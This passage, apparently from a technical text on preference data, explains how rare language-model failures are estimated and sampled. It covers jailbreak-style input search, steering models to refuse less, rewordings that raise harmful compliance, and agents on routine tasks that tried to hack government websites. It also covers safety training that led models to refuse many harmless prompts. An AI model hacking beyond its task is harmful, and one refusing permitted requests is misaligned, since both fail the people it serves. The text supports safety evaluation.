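The methods described so far select from prompts that the developer already has. A log of 10 million turns will probably contain no example of a situation that comes up once in a billion turns. But ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so such a situation would come up two or three times a day. Physicists and engineers have long had ways to study events too rare to wait for, and several groups have recently adapted these to language models. Most of this work aims to estimate failure rates, but a developer can use the same methods to find prompts worth labelling.

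### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure can be rare because the prompt is rare or because the bad response is. Suppose someone describes an overdose as a joke, in a dialect the model handles badly. Few people will ever send that message, but the model may fail on it half the time. A question about taking ibuprofen with food is common, and the model may answer it dangerously once in 100,000 tries. If p(x) is the share of real use that consists of prompt x, and f(x) is the chance that the model fails on it, the overall failure rate is

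μ = Σ p(x) · f(x), summed over all prompts

The two cases need different remedies in a preference dataset. If the overdose message is missing, the developer has to find or write it. With the ibuprofen question, the developer already has the prompt but will probably not see the dangerous answer, because only about one in 50,000 pairs of sampled responses will contain one.

### What plain sampling costs

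Suppose a developer draws n prompts from real use, gets one response to each and counts the failures. The expected count is nμ and its standard deviation is about √(nμ), so

relative error ≈ 1 / √(nμ)

Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore requires observing about 100 failures. If the model fails once in a million turns, that means about 100 million draws, ten times the size of the invented log. A person or an automated grader also has to judge every response.

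### Importance sampling over prompts

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing dangerous prompts more often and giving each one a smaller weight. Let q(x) be the chance of drawing prompt x under the new design. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

To estimate the right-hand side, the developer draws prompts from q and averages y · p(x)/q(x), where y is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. As with Horvitz-Thompson weights, the estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every prompt on which the model can fail.

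Suppose one region of prompts, such as messages about mixing a particular medicine with alcohol, makes up 10^−5 of traffic. The model fails there 10% of the time and never fails anywhere else, so the true failure rate is 10^−6. The developer takes half the draws from the region and half from ordinary traffic. The region's share of the draws is then 50,000 times its share of traffic, so each of its prompts has a weight of 1/50,000, or 2 × 10^−5. In 2,000 draws, about 1,000 come from the region and about 100 of those fail:

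estimate = 100 × (2 × 10^−5) / 2,000 = 10^−6

The number of failures typically varies by about 10 from sample to sample, so the relative error is about 10%. With 2,000 draws, the developer has matched the precision of 100 million plain draws.

This saving assumes that the developer knows where the failures are, can draw prompts from that region in their natural proportions, and knows what share of traffic the region makes up. If the developer assumes a share of 10^−5 but the true share is 3 × 10^−5, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and the developer could not detect the error from the sample.

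### When failures also occur elsewhere

Now suppose the model also fails on one in a million prompts outside the region. The true rate doubles to 2 × 10^−6. With 2,000 draws, the result depends on how many of them fall outside:

| Share of draws outside the region | Weight of a failure there | Chance of seeing one | Estimate without one | Estimate with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 10^−6 | – |
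| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion | 10^−6 | 500 |
| Half | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^−6 | 0.001 |

If every draw comes from the region, the estimate is half the true rate however large the sample is. If a tiny share of draws comes from outside, the estimate is unbiased, but a single failure there would produce an estimated failure rate of 500, when no rate can exceed 1.

Mixing in ordinary traffic prevents such absurd values. If a share λ of the draws comes from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the estimate is at worst about as noisy as plain sampling with λn draws. But mixing rarely finds the failures outside the region. In the last row of the table, the estimate is still half the true rate 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, 1,000 ordinary draws without a failure only show that the rate outside the region is below 0.3%. An accurate report would give the region's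 contribution as 10^−6 and state the 0.3% bound separately.

### Learning the region from failures

The cross-entropy method, which dates from the 1990s, lets a developer start without knowing where the failures are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to language models that are almost always right ("five nines" means 99.999% reliable). They turned school maths problems into nine templates with slots for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions. A model answered each version several times, and a failure meant that the majority answer was wrong. The method works as follows:

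1. Start with every value in every slot equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of versions, run the model and keep the failures.
3. For each slot, calculate the share of failures that each value accounts for, weighting every failure by p/q to undo the distortion so far.
4. Move the slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, mix in some of the original distribution (10–50% in these tests) and use the result for importance sampling.

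The name comes from step 3, which minimises the cross-entropy between the sampling distribution and an ideal one that would draw only failures. If one of a slot's ten values accounts for 82% of failures, its probability of being sampled rises from 10% to 17% after one round and to about 57% after ten.

Real failures were often this concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had 82% of its failures when one fraction was 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, the method matched the precision of plain sampling with 1/156 as many model runs. It saved no runs on a third template, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out.

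The 156-fold saving also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Voting removes the model's random errors and leaves the consistent ones, which are easier to locate. But users normally see a single response, so the largest savings apply to a failure rate that users don't experience.

The method also can't adjust its sampling distribution until it has drawn some failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 1,000 draws have about a 1% chance of producing even one. A developer looking for failures this rare would need larger batches or some measure of how close a response came to failing.

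### Searching without a template

Most real prompts aren't templates with slots to fill. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first tests on language models that searched over whole inputs. They gave three small models strings of random tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and source. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would almost never have found an input that produced the target.

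In tests, two kinds of importance sampling did better than methods that fitted a curve to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to rare outputs. One used gradients to find tokens that pushed the model towards the target output, then drew those tokens more often. The other, adapted from a program that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs closer to producing the target output. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

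Wu and Hilton studied single tokens after random strings, which are very different from harmful advice in a conversation. Their more useful point for feedback data is that any red-teaming method can also estimate a failure rate, as long as the researcher can calculate p(x)/q(x) for each input it finds. They could calculate this ratio because they had defined p themselves.

### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model's own sampling unchanged but draws more continuations from beginnings that look likely to lead to the rare event. The researcher divides the event into stages and estimates the probability of each stage from samples that reached the one before. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage is reached.

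Liu and colleagues use a version called Weighted Ensemble to estimate how often a model gives a bad response to one fixed prompt. Suppose the method starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, then pauses after a few tokens to sort them. If 98 look harmless and two seem like they might turn toxic, it draws 50 copies from each group. Each harmless copy now weighs 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each suspect copy weighs 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The copies then continue separately until the next pause. If five of the suspect copies end up toxic and no others do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

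The method keeps each group's total weight the same when it copies or drops members, so the estimate is unbiased however it sorts them. But bad sorting makes the estimate very noisy. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of turning a children's story toxic. Sorting first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score gave an estimate as precise as one from about 2.2 times as many plain samples. That figure fell to 0.38 for sorting by the toxicity score alone, probably because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end, and to 0.18 for random sorting. Even with the best sorting, estimates from separate runs varied by more than the probability itself.

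A developer who later changes the definition of a failure can reuse these samples, because they all came from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, estimates from the reused samples stayed within about 14% of the reference value, while two methods that targeted the original definition during sampling were off by up to 61%. Definitions of harm change over time. For example, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in 2025.

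Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. They found that searches over inputs often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest targets because they never found an input that produced the target. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have, because their scoring couldn't handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu replaced the scoring and ran splitting on the model's internal activations instead of its input.

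When overestimates and underestimates are about equally harmful, the paper's method was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates are much worse, an earlier method that tended to guess too high did better, so a developer worried about missing a fatal failure might reasonably prefer it. But both methods work on activations and produce no prompts for annotators to label.

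### Making bad responses more common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking a single response to each request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but with 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

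To avoid sampling 10,000 responses every time, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This is importance sampling again, applied to responses instead of prompts. To stop a few huge weights from dominating the estimate, they blended the two models' predictions or let the unsafe version write only the opening words. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

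They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful response from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. Rare prompts and rare responses are therefore hard to separate, because a response that almost never follows one wording may be common after another. A developer who wants annotators to see such a failure might find one more easily by rewording the prompt 25 times than by sampling a million responses.

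It is also hard to check whether new training has made a rare failure rarer, because two samples with no failures can't show which model fails less often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that reverses the change safety training made to a model's next-token probabilities, and continues past the model as it was before that training until failures become common. The method measures the failure rate there with about 1,000 labelled responses, estimates how fast the rate falls as the reversal weakens, and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. A developer could use it to compare a model before and after training on new preference labels, but a factor of three is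 too rough to detect a small improvement.

None of this guarantees that the bad responses look like ones the original model would write. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by generating a billion responses from a small model to build a large collection of its real rare outputs, then comparing several ways of producing similar outputs with less compute. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute but gave unrealistic results. Fine-tuning it on real examples worked better, but took about a million model runs to overtake the methods that used less compute. On one task involving profanity, a steered model produced mostly gibberish with a swear word in it. If annotators reject gibberish in favour of a good answer, the reward model almost certainly gains nothing new from the comparison. Blending the altered model with the original made the outputs more realistic,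 so developers who use an altered model to generate bad responses should do the same.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks at a scale nobody can test. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful response, even when that probability is tiny, and look at how the largest of these grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n. In an invented case, suppose it is 16 for the top prompt in 100 and 8 for the top prompt in 1,000, so it halves with each tenfold increase. Then it should be about 2 for the top prompt in 100,000:

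| Top prompt in | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably find nothing, yet one prompt in 100,000 would produce a harmful response about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in each test set. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this kind of forecast. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a bell curve did so 72% of the time. To limit computation, most of these tests measured the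 probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they understate the overall chance of harmful help.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and differ only in number. They can show a developer that 1,000 clean results mean little, but they can't show which prompt will cause trouble, and they don't cover kinds of use missing from the test set.

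### Turning a search into labels

When a search finds a failure, the best next step is often to look for similar messages in the log. For example, if a template search finds that the model miscalculates doses given in teaspoons, the developer can search the log for real messages that give doses in teaspoons, make them a stratum and sample from it. Unlike prompts from the template search, these have real wording and known inclusion probabilities.

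Searches can also show which logged prompts are worth sampling more than twice. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave each of 5,694 safety-test prompts to the model Qwen 2.5 7B five times. The model never failed on 4,923 of them, but 16% of those produced at least one failure in 150 further tries. A classifier trained only on the first five tries ranked the apparently safe prompts by risk, and the top tenth contained 25% of the hidden failures. On a second model, the top tenth contained 19%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well on the first model.

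An AI judge labelled these failures, and it agreed with a human on 80% of a sample. Repeated sampling magnifies a judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, then 14% of safe prompts will appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. Only 3.8% of the apparently safe prompts failed on the second model, so the false-alarm rate there must have been lower than one in 1,000, but false alarms could still account for some of the 16%. A person should check every supposed failure before it is used as the rejected response in a comparison.

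Developers also shouldn't rely on a single search. Kim and colleagues suggest training on the inputs their method finds. Wu and Hilton note that this is essentially adversarial training, in which training against one search method generally gives poor protection against others. A developer could run two different searches, train on the prompts from one, and test on the prompts from the other.

### Why an invented prompt can't give a failure rate

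A researcher can estimate the chance of a bad response to one fixed prompt without knowing how often people send it, but estimating an overall failure rate also requires p(x), each prompt's share of use. Kim and colleagues knew p(x) because they built the templates, and Wu and Hilton knew it because they defined the random strings. No one knows the probability that a real user will send a message a nurse made up, so researchers can train the model on that message but can't use it on its own to estimate how often users will encounter a failure. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find prompts so unusual that nobody would send them.

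Even when a situation never appears in a log, the log can at least be used to set an upper limit on how common it is. Suppose experts write 200 versions of a new kind of emergency, and the model fails on 10% of them. Suppose also that a classifier able to catch 80% of such messages finds none in the invented log of 10 million turns. By the rule of three, these messages make up at most 3 / (0.8 × 10 million) of traffic, or about 3.8 in 10 million. If the model fails as often on real versions as on the written ones, a service with 2.5 billion similar messages a day would have between zero and about 94 of these failures a day. That range may be enough to decide whether the scenario deserves labels, though it excludes people whose messages never enter the log.

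A language model that imitates users can assign a probability to any prompt, including one too rare to appear in the logs. Angell and colleagues think that building such a model of ordinary users would be extremely valuable, and Xun and colleagues suggest using one to find which prompts trigger a behaviour. But a failure rate estimated this way applies to the simulated users, who may differ from real ones. Developers can check the user model against logs only for kinds of prompt that are common enough to count. If its estimates for those are wrong by a factor of ten, there is little reason to trust its estimate for an event that occurs once in a billion turns.

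### Writing prompts that resemble real ones

The rewording experiment showed that small differences in wording can change a failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a single written version of a situation is poor evidence of how often a model would fail in the real one. Models can also often recognise artificial prompts and may behave better on them.

Separating the facts from the wording can make written prompts more realistic. A poison-centre nurse could specify what the person took, how much and how long ago, what they are likely to leave out, and what a good response has to ask. Several people, or a model working from real messages on safer topics, could then write the message at different lengths and in different languages and moods. The nurse would check that each version still describes the same emergency, because a careless rewording could change the dose or remove the only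 clue.

Each dangerous scenario should also have a harmless version. If every training prompt that mentions an empty pill bottle is an emergency, the model may learn to tell anyone who mentions one to go to hospital. A version in which the bottle held a month's supply of vitamins that has run out teaches the model to look at the details. The harmless versions need extra labels, but annotators can judge most of them quickly.

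To test whether written prompts are realistic, the developer can show people pairs of prompts, one real and one written, and ask which is real. In 100 pairs, more than about 60 correct answers would be unlikely by chance. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions passed a similar test with an AI judge. The comparison needs real prompts of roughly the same kind, so for a situation that has never appeared in a log, the developer would have to use real prompts from the most similar situation that has.

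### Abilities that old logs can't contain

When a model gains a new ability, existing logs contain no examples of how people will use it or what will go wrong. Some of the resulting failures follow ordinary requests. Xun and colleagues cite cases from 2026 in which AI agents working on routine data-retrieval tasks tried to hack government websites. The same requests would have been harmless if sent to a model that could only write text.

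Developers can create new prompts with little effort by attaching new tools to old requests. "Clear out the old customer records" may already be in the log as a request for advice. Adding the definition of a tool that deletes records turns it into an agentic prompt in a real user's words. The developer then runs the model against a copy of a database, so that annotators can see what it would have deleted as well as what it wrote. These prompts won't match the frequencies of real agentic requests, though, because people ask for different things once they know that the model can act.

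Experts need to supply the requests that nobody has yet had a reason to make. A developer about to launch a payment tool could list every action the tool allows, mark the irreversible ones, and ask payment-fraud investigators how each could go wrong. Their scenarios might include a supplier's email with altered bank details or a user who has confused two accounts. The developer can then search through variations in the amounts, names and order of events for versions on which the model fails, and annotators can label those.

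After the launch, the developer can look for logged turns that match each written scenario. The developer can use these matches to measure the scenario's share of use and start replacing the written prompts with real ones. Scenarios with no match after several months may be impossible or just rare, and the developer can't tell which from the log. Whether to keep labelling them depends on how much harm one failure would do.

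## Correcting for oversampling in estimates and in training

The harm-weighted plan labels 5,914 routine prompts, 13,086 sensitive ones and all 1,000 critical ones. Sensitive prompts therefore make up 65% of the labels but only 1% of the invented log. Any failure rate estimated from these labels has to be corrected for this difference. Making the same correction in training could lose the benefit of oversampling.

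### Weighting the final sample

With the failure rates assumed earlier (1% of routine prompts, 5% of sensitive ones and 10% of critical ones), the sampling weights and expected results are:

| Stratum | In the frame | Labelled | Weight | Failures seen | Failures estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,899,000 | 5,914 | 1,674 | 59 | 99,000 |
| Sensitive | 100,000 | 13,086 | 7.6 | 654 | 5,000 |
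| Critical | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The raw sample has 813 failures in 20,000 labels, a rate of 4.1%. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is about 104,100 failures in 10 million turns, which corrects the rate to 1.04%.

This correction costs precision, because a few thousand routine labels now largely determine the answer. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the cost as an effective sample size, the number of labels that a simple random sample would need to be equally precise. Suppose the outcomes y are independent, have the same variance S², and are unrelated to the weights. The weighted average is Σwy / Σw, so each outcome is multiplied by w / Σw, and the variance of the average is

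V = S² · Σw² / (Σw)²

A simple random sample of m labels has a variance of S²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the invented sample, the weights add up to 10 million and their squares add up to about 16.57 billion, so m is about 6,035. For an outcome unrelated to the strata, such as whether the user wrote in Portuguese, the 20,000 labels give an estimate no more precise than 6,035 randomly sampled labels would.

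The equivalent random sample size depends on what is being estimated. Failure rates differ between strata, and for the overall failure rate these labels give about the same precision as 6,280 random ones. For total harm, with harm weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, a simple random sample would need to cover about 9.5 million of the 10 million turns to be as precise. An estimate for the sensitive stratum alone loses no precision to weighting, because all its labels have the same weight.

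### Trimming large weights

Trimming caps the largest weights, which makes an estimate less noisy but biased. In the invented sample, a cap of 500 would not be worthwhile. The effective sample size would rise only to about 6,320, because nearly a third of the labels share the large weight. Sensitive and critical prompts would get too much weight, so the estimated failure rate would average 1.13% instead of 1.04%.

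Trimming is more useful when a single label could dominate the result. Suppose the classifier left another 200 critical turns in the routine stratum, and the model fails on 80 of them. If a routine failure counts as one unit of harm and a critical failure as 10,000, the true total is about 2.4 million units, including 0.8 million from these 80 failures. The sample has a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is about 1.6 million. If the sample contains one, that prompt alone adds 1,674 × 10,000, or 16.7 million, raising the estimate to 18.3 million.

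If the developer limits any one prompt's contribution to 1 million, the estimate in the second case falls to 2.6 million. That is close to the true value only because the limit happened to be about right. It would be more informative to report the estimate with and without the limit, and to search the routine stratum for similar turns.

Developers can also limit the weights before drawing the sample by choosing part of each stratum's share at random. Unlike trimming, this adds no bias.

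### Samples that weights can't correct

A sampling weight removes bias only if the developer knows the true inclusion probability. If a prompt's true chance of being sampled is q but the developer uses q̂, the prompt contributes y · q/q̂ on average instead of y. For red-team prompts and voluntary ratings, q is unknown, and trimming doesn't help because it makes the weights smaller but no more accurate.

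Taking failures and good responses from different sources can bias a model trained on them. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people at random from the whole country. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, so the study would confuse the causes of cancer with the habits of people who see doctors. A developer who takes failures from users' complaints and good responses from a random sample of the log could make the same mistake. A model trained on these data to predict failures would partly learn to predict who complains. Taking both groups from users who sent feedback removes the mismatch, but then the results apply only to those users.

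### Whether to weight the training loss

For training, a developer could multiply each comparison's loss by its sampling weight w:

Σ w · [−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

With full weights, routine prompts account for 99% of the total weight and critical prompts for 0.01%, as in a random sample. Without weights, the shares are 30% routine, 65% sensitive and 5% critical.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out in 2000 when this choice matters, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short version of the argument. Take one prompt and one pair of responses. Let p* be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response, and p the reward model's prediction. The expected loss is

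H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the unavoidable loss from annotators' disagreement and doesn't depend on the model. The KL term is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. The expected loss over the dataset is the average of the sum of these two terms, with each kind of prompt weighted by its share of the sample. If one setting of the reward model makes every KL term zero, it gives the lowest expected loss whatever the shares are.

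Unweighted training therefore finds the true preferences, given enough data, if the model can represent them and the developer selected comparisons without looking at the verdicts. In that case, weights would only make the fit noisier. A model that can't represent the true preferences, which statisticians call misspecified, will make some errors however much data it has, and the weights influence where those errors occur.

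Suppose annotators prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question 90% of the time on routine prompts, 50% on sensitive ones and 10% on critical ones. A reward model that can distinguish the groups learns all three figures with or without weights. A cruder model that can only predict one figure for all prompts would predict 60% without weights and 90% with them. The weighted figure is closer to the average across the log, but both are far too high for critical prompts.

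Real reward models are probably misspecified to some degree. For example, a single score per response can't represent annotators who prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. But when the purpose is to prevent severe harm, weighting the sample to match the log moves the remaining errors towards critical prompts. If the developer wants to change the sample's shares of prompts, harm is a better basis for the weights than frequency in the log.

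Weighting cannot replace oversampling. Suppose a random sample contains two critical prompts, and the developer weights them so that together they make up 5% of the total weight. They then have as much influence as 1,000 critical prompts would have in the oversampled design, but provide only two prompts' worth of information. The effective sample size of the whole dataset falls to about 770.

The reward model and the policy can train on different prompts, so the developer can also label mostly sensitive prompts and still train the policy on a more ordinary mix. DPO doesn't allow this because it uses one set of prompts for both.

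### Selecting by verdict

Estimates need correcting when selection depends on the outcome. In King and Zeng's data on wars, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries recorded a war. They recommend collecting every war and only a small sample of peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. Logistic regression on such a sample still estimates the effect of each explanatory variable correctly, but it greatly overstates how likely war is.

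The remedy, called prior correction, adjusts the intercept, the constant in the model's log-odds. If τ is the true share of events and ȳ their share of the sample, King and Zeng subtract

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

If a developer trains a failure classifier on equal numbers of failures and successes when the true failure rate is 1.04%, prior correction subtracts 4.56 from the predicted log-odds. A prompt that the uncorrected classifier rates as 90% likely to cause a failure then has a corrected probability of about 9%. The developer can instead weight failures by τ/ȳ and successes by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), where τ is the true failure rate and ȳ is the share of failures in the training data. Weighting uses the data less efficiently than prior correction but tolerates model misspecification better.

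Preference datasets can have the same problem if developers filter them after labelling. Suppose annotators prefer a refusal to a helpful answer in 30% of comparisons. To strengthen the safety signal, the developer keeps every comparison that the refusal won and one in five of those it lost. Refusals now win 68% of the remaining comparisons, and a reward model trained on them will favour refusing, even if the dataset is very large. Giving five times as much weight to the remaining comparisons that the refusal lost would correct this.

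The small-gap method of Qi and colleagues also selects by verdict, because it gives priority to pairs whose label contradicts the selecting model. If 75% of annotators agree with that model about a pair, the method is most likely to keep the verdicts of the other 25%. Its good benchmark results suggest that this selection did little harm on average in those datasets, but it could matter where annotators often disagree.

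### Why weights can fade in large networks

Shimodaira's argument is about the minimum of the loss, but a large network may fit every training label and then keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights then largely stop affecting the network's predictions. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights.

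The form of the loss explains this. For a large score gap m, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w has the same effect as reducing the gap by ln w, which is about 7.4 for a routine prompt's weight of 1,674. This is a big change when typical gaps are around 2 but makes little difference once they have grown to 200.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) refined this result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proving that if a linear model can separate the data perfectly, weights affect how fast training converges but not the solution it reaches. Weights still affect the solution when the model can't separate the data. Disagreement among annotators doesn't guarantee that weights will matter, because a large network can memorize inconsistent labels. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels,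 the weights still had little effect.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the fading effect of weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls like 1/m^α, where m is the gap. A weight w then multiplies the required gap by w^(1/α) instead of adding ln w to it, so its effect persists as the gaps grow. On image datasets with unbalanced groups, this improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. Using such a loss for a reward model would also change what its scores mean, since they would no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

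Most reward models probably stop training long before the effect of loss weights fades. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with extreme weights its behaviour took over 100 passes to settle. InstructGPT's reward model could overfit within a single pass, so its developers had reason to stop early. Weights can still have a large effect at that point, but how large depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer penalises large parameters. Choosing which examples to include is an easier way to control the mix. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, removing examples of one class changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the loss failed to reverse the change.

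Developers can also repeat rare examples. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating examples is equivalent to weighting them when every update uses the whole dataset, but not when updates use small batches, as they do in practice. The paper's method for rare languages starts with heavy repetition to learn faster, then reduces it to avoid overfitting. A developer with 1,000 critical prompts could try the same schedule.

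### A test on reward models

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a reward model weighted to correct for a change in responses rather than prompts. As the policy trains, its responses drift away from the ones that annotators compared, so the method retrains the reward model with more weight on comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. The share of each prompt cancels out of these weights.

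On a summarization task, summaries from the full method won 71.7% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Besides weighting the reward model, the full method changes the drift penalty to measure drift from a more recent version of the policy. The penalty change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, with another reward model as the judge.

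To keep the estimates stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, a smooth alternative to trimming. The same power would turn a routine prompt's weight of 1,674 into 1.007, which is practically no weighting. Response weights vary over a much wider range, so they still have some effect at that power, but the experiment provides little evidence about how full sampling weights would affect a reward model. A square root would be a more meaningful compromise for prompts, giving weights of 41, 2.8 and 1.

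### Protecting the worst group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a group-robust objective adjusts them during training to favour whichever group the model handles worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this to DPO by minimising the largest group loss:

minimise over π: max over g of Loss_g(π)

The algorithm repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and η is 1. After one update, their weights are 27%, 33% and 40%. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the group with the highest loss would have 87% of the weight. In training, its loss should fall as it receives more weight, which slows the shift.

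Ramesh and colleagues' objective significantly improved results for the worst-off groups in experiments on opinion data from different populations. They suggest that the groups could also be topics, such as helpful and harmful requests, but warn that the objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance. They also offer a version that balances worst-group and average performance.

When groups are defined by stakes, the objective may prioritize the wrong group. If annotators split evenly over which of two poems is better, the loss on poems can't fall below about 0.69 unless the model memorizes the labels. A critical group on which annotators nearly all agree could have a much lower loss and still contain a few fatal errors, so the algorithm would give more and more weight to poems. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, estimated from repeat labels, would reduce this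 problem. Multiplying the result by a harm weight would make the objective account for stakes again.

Small groups also limit what the method can guarantee. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends it to cover changes in prompts and in preferences within each group. Its bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size. If that group had 1,000 critical prompts, halving the bound would take 16,000, and more routine labels wouldn't help. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy, so real models may do better.

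Results in related areas are encouraging. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a small study on maths problems where this kind of weighting raised first-try accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. A simpler version reached 37.7% but concentrated on about 12 groups instead of 24.

Group-robust weights can also lose their effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) that when linear models and very wide networks train until they fit all the data, adaptive weights like these produce nearly the same model as no weights. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Developers who use group-robust weights therefore have to stop training early or use a strong penalty.

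### When oversampling causes needless refusals

A dataset full of harmful requests can teach a model to refuse too much. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports what happened when two models trained only on adversarial harmful prompts:

| Measure | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 3B model, before | 3B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 11.5% | 2.1–3.1% | 20.1% | 0.9–1.1% |
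| Refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks | 20–22% | 74–84% | 14–22% | 90–94% |
| Refusals of plain harmless prompts | 4.5% | 32–36% | 5.1% | 44–55% |

The row on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks combines two test sets, and the ranges after training also cover different methods of selecting the harmful training prompts. Needless refusals rose sharply with every method, and cleverer selection made little difference.

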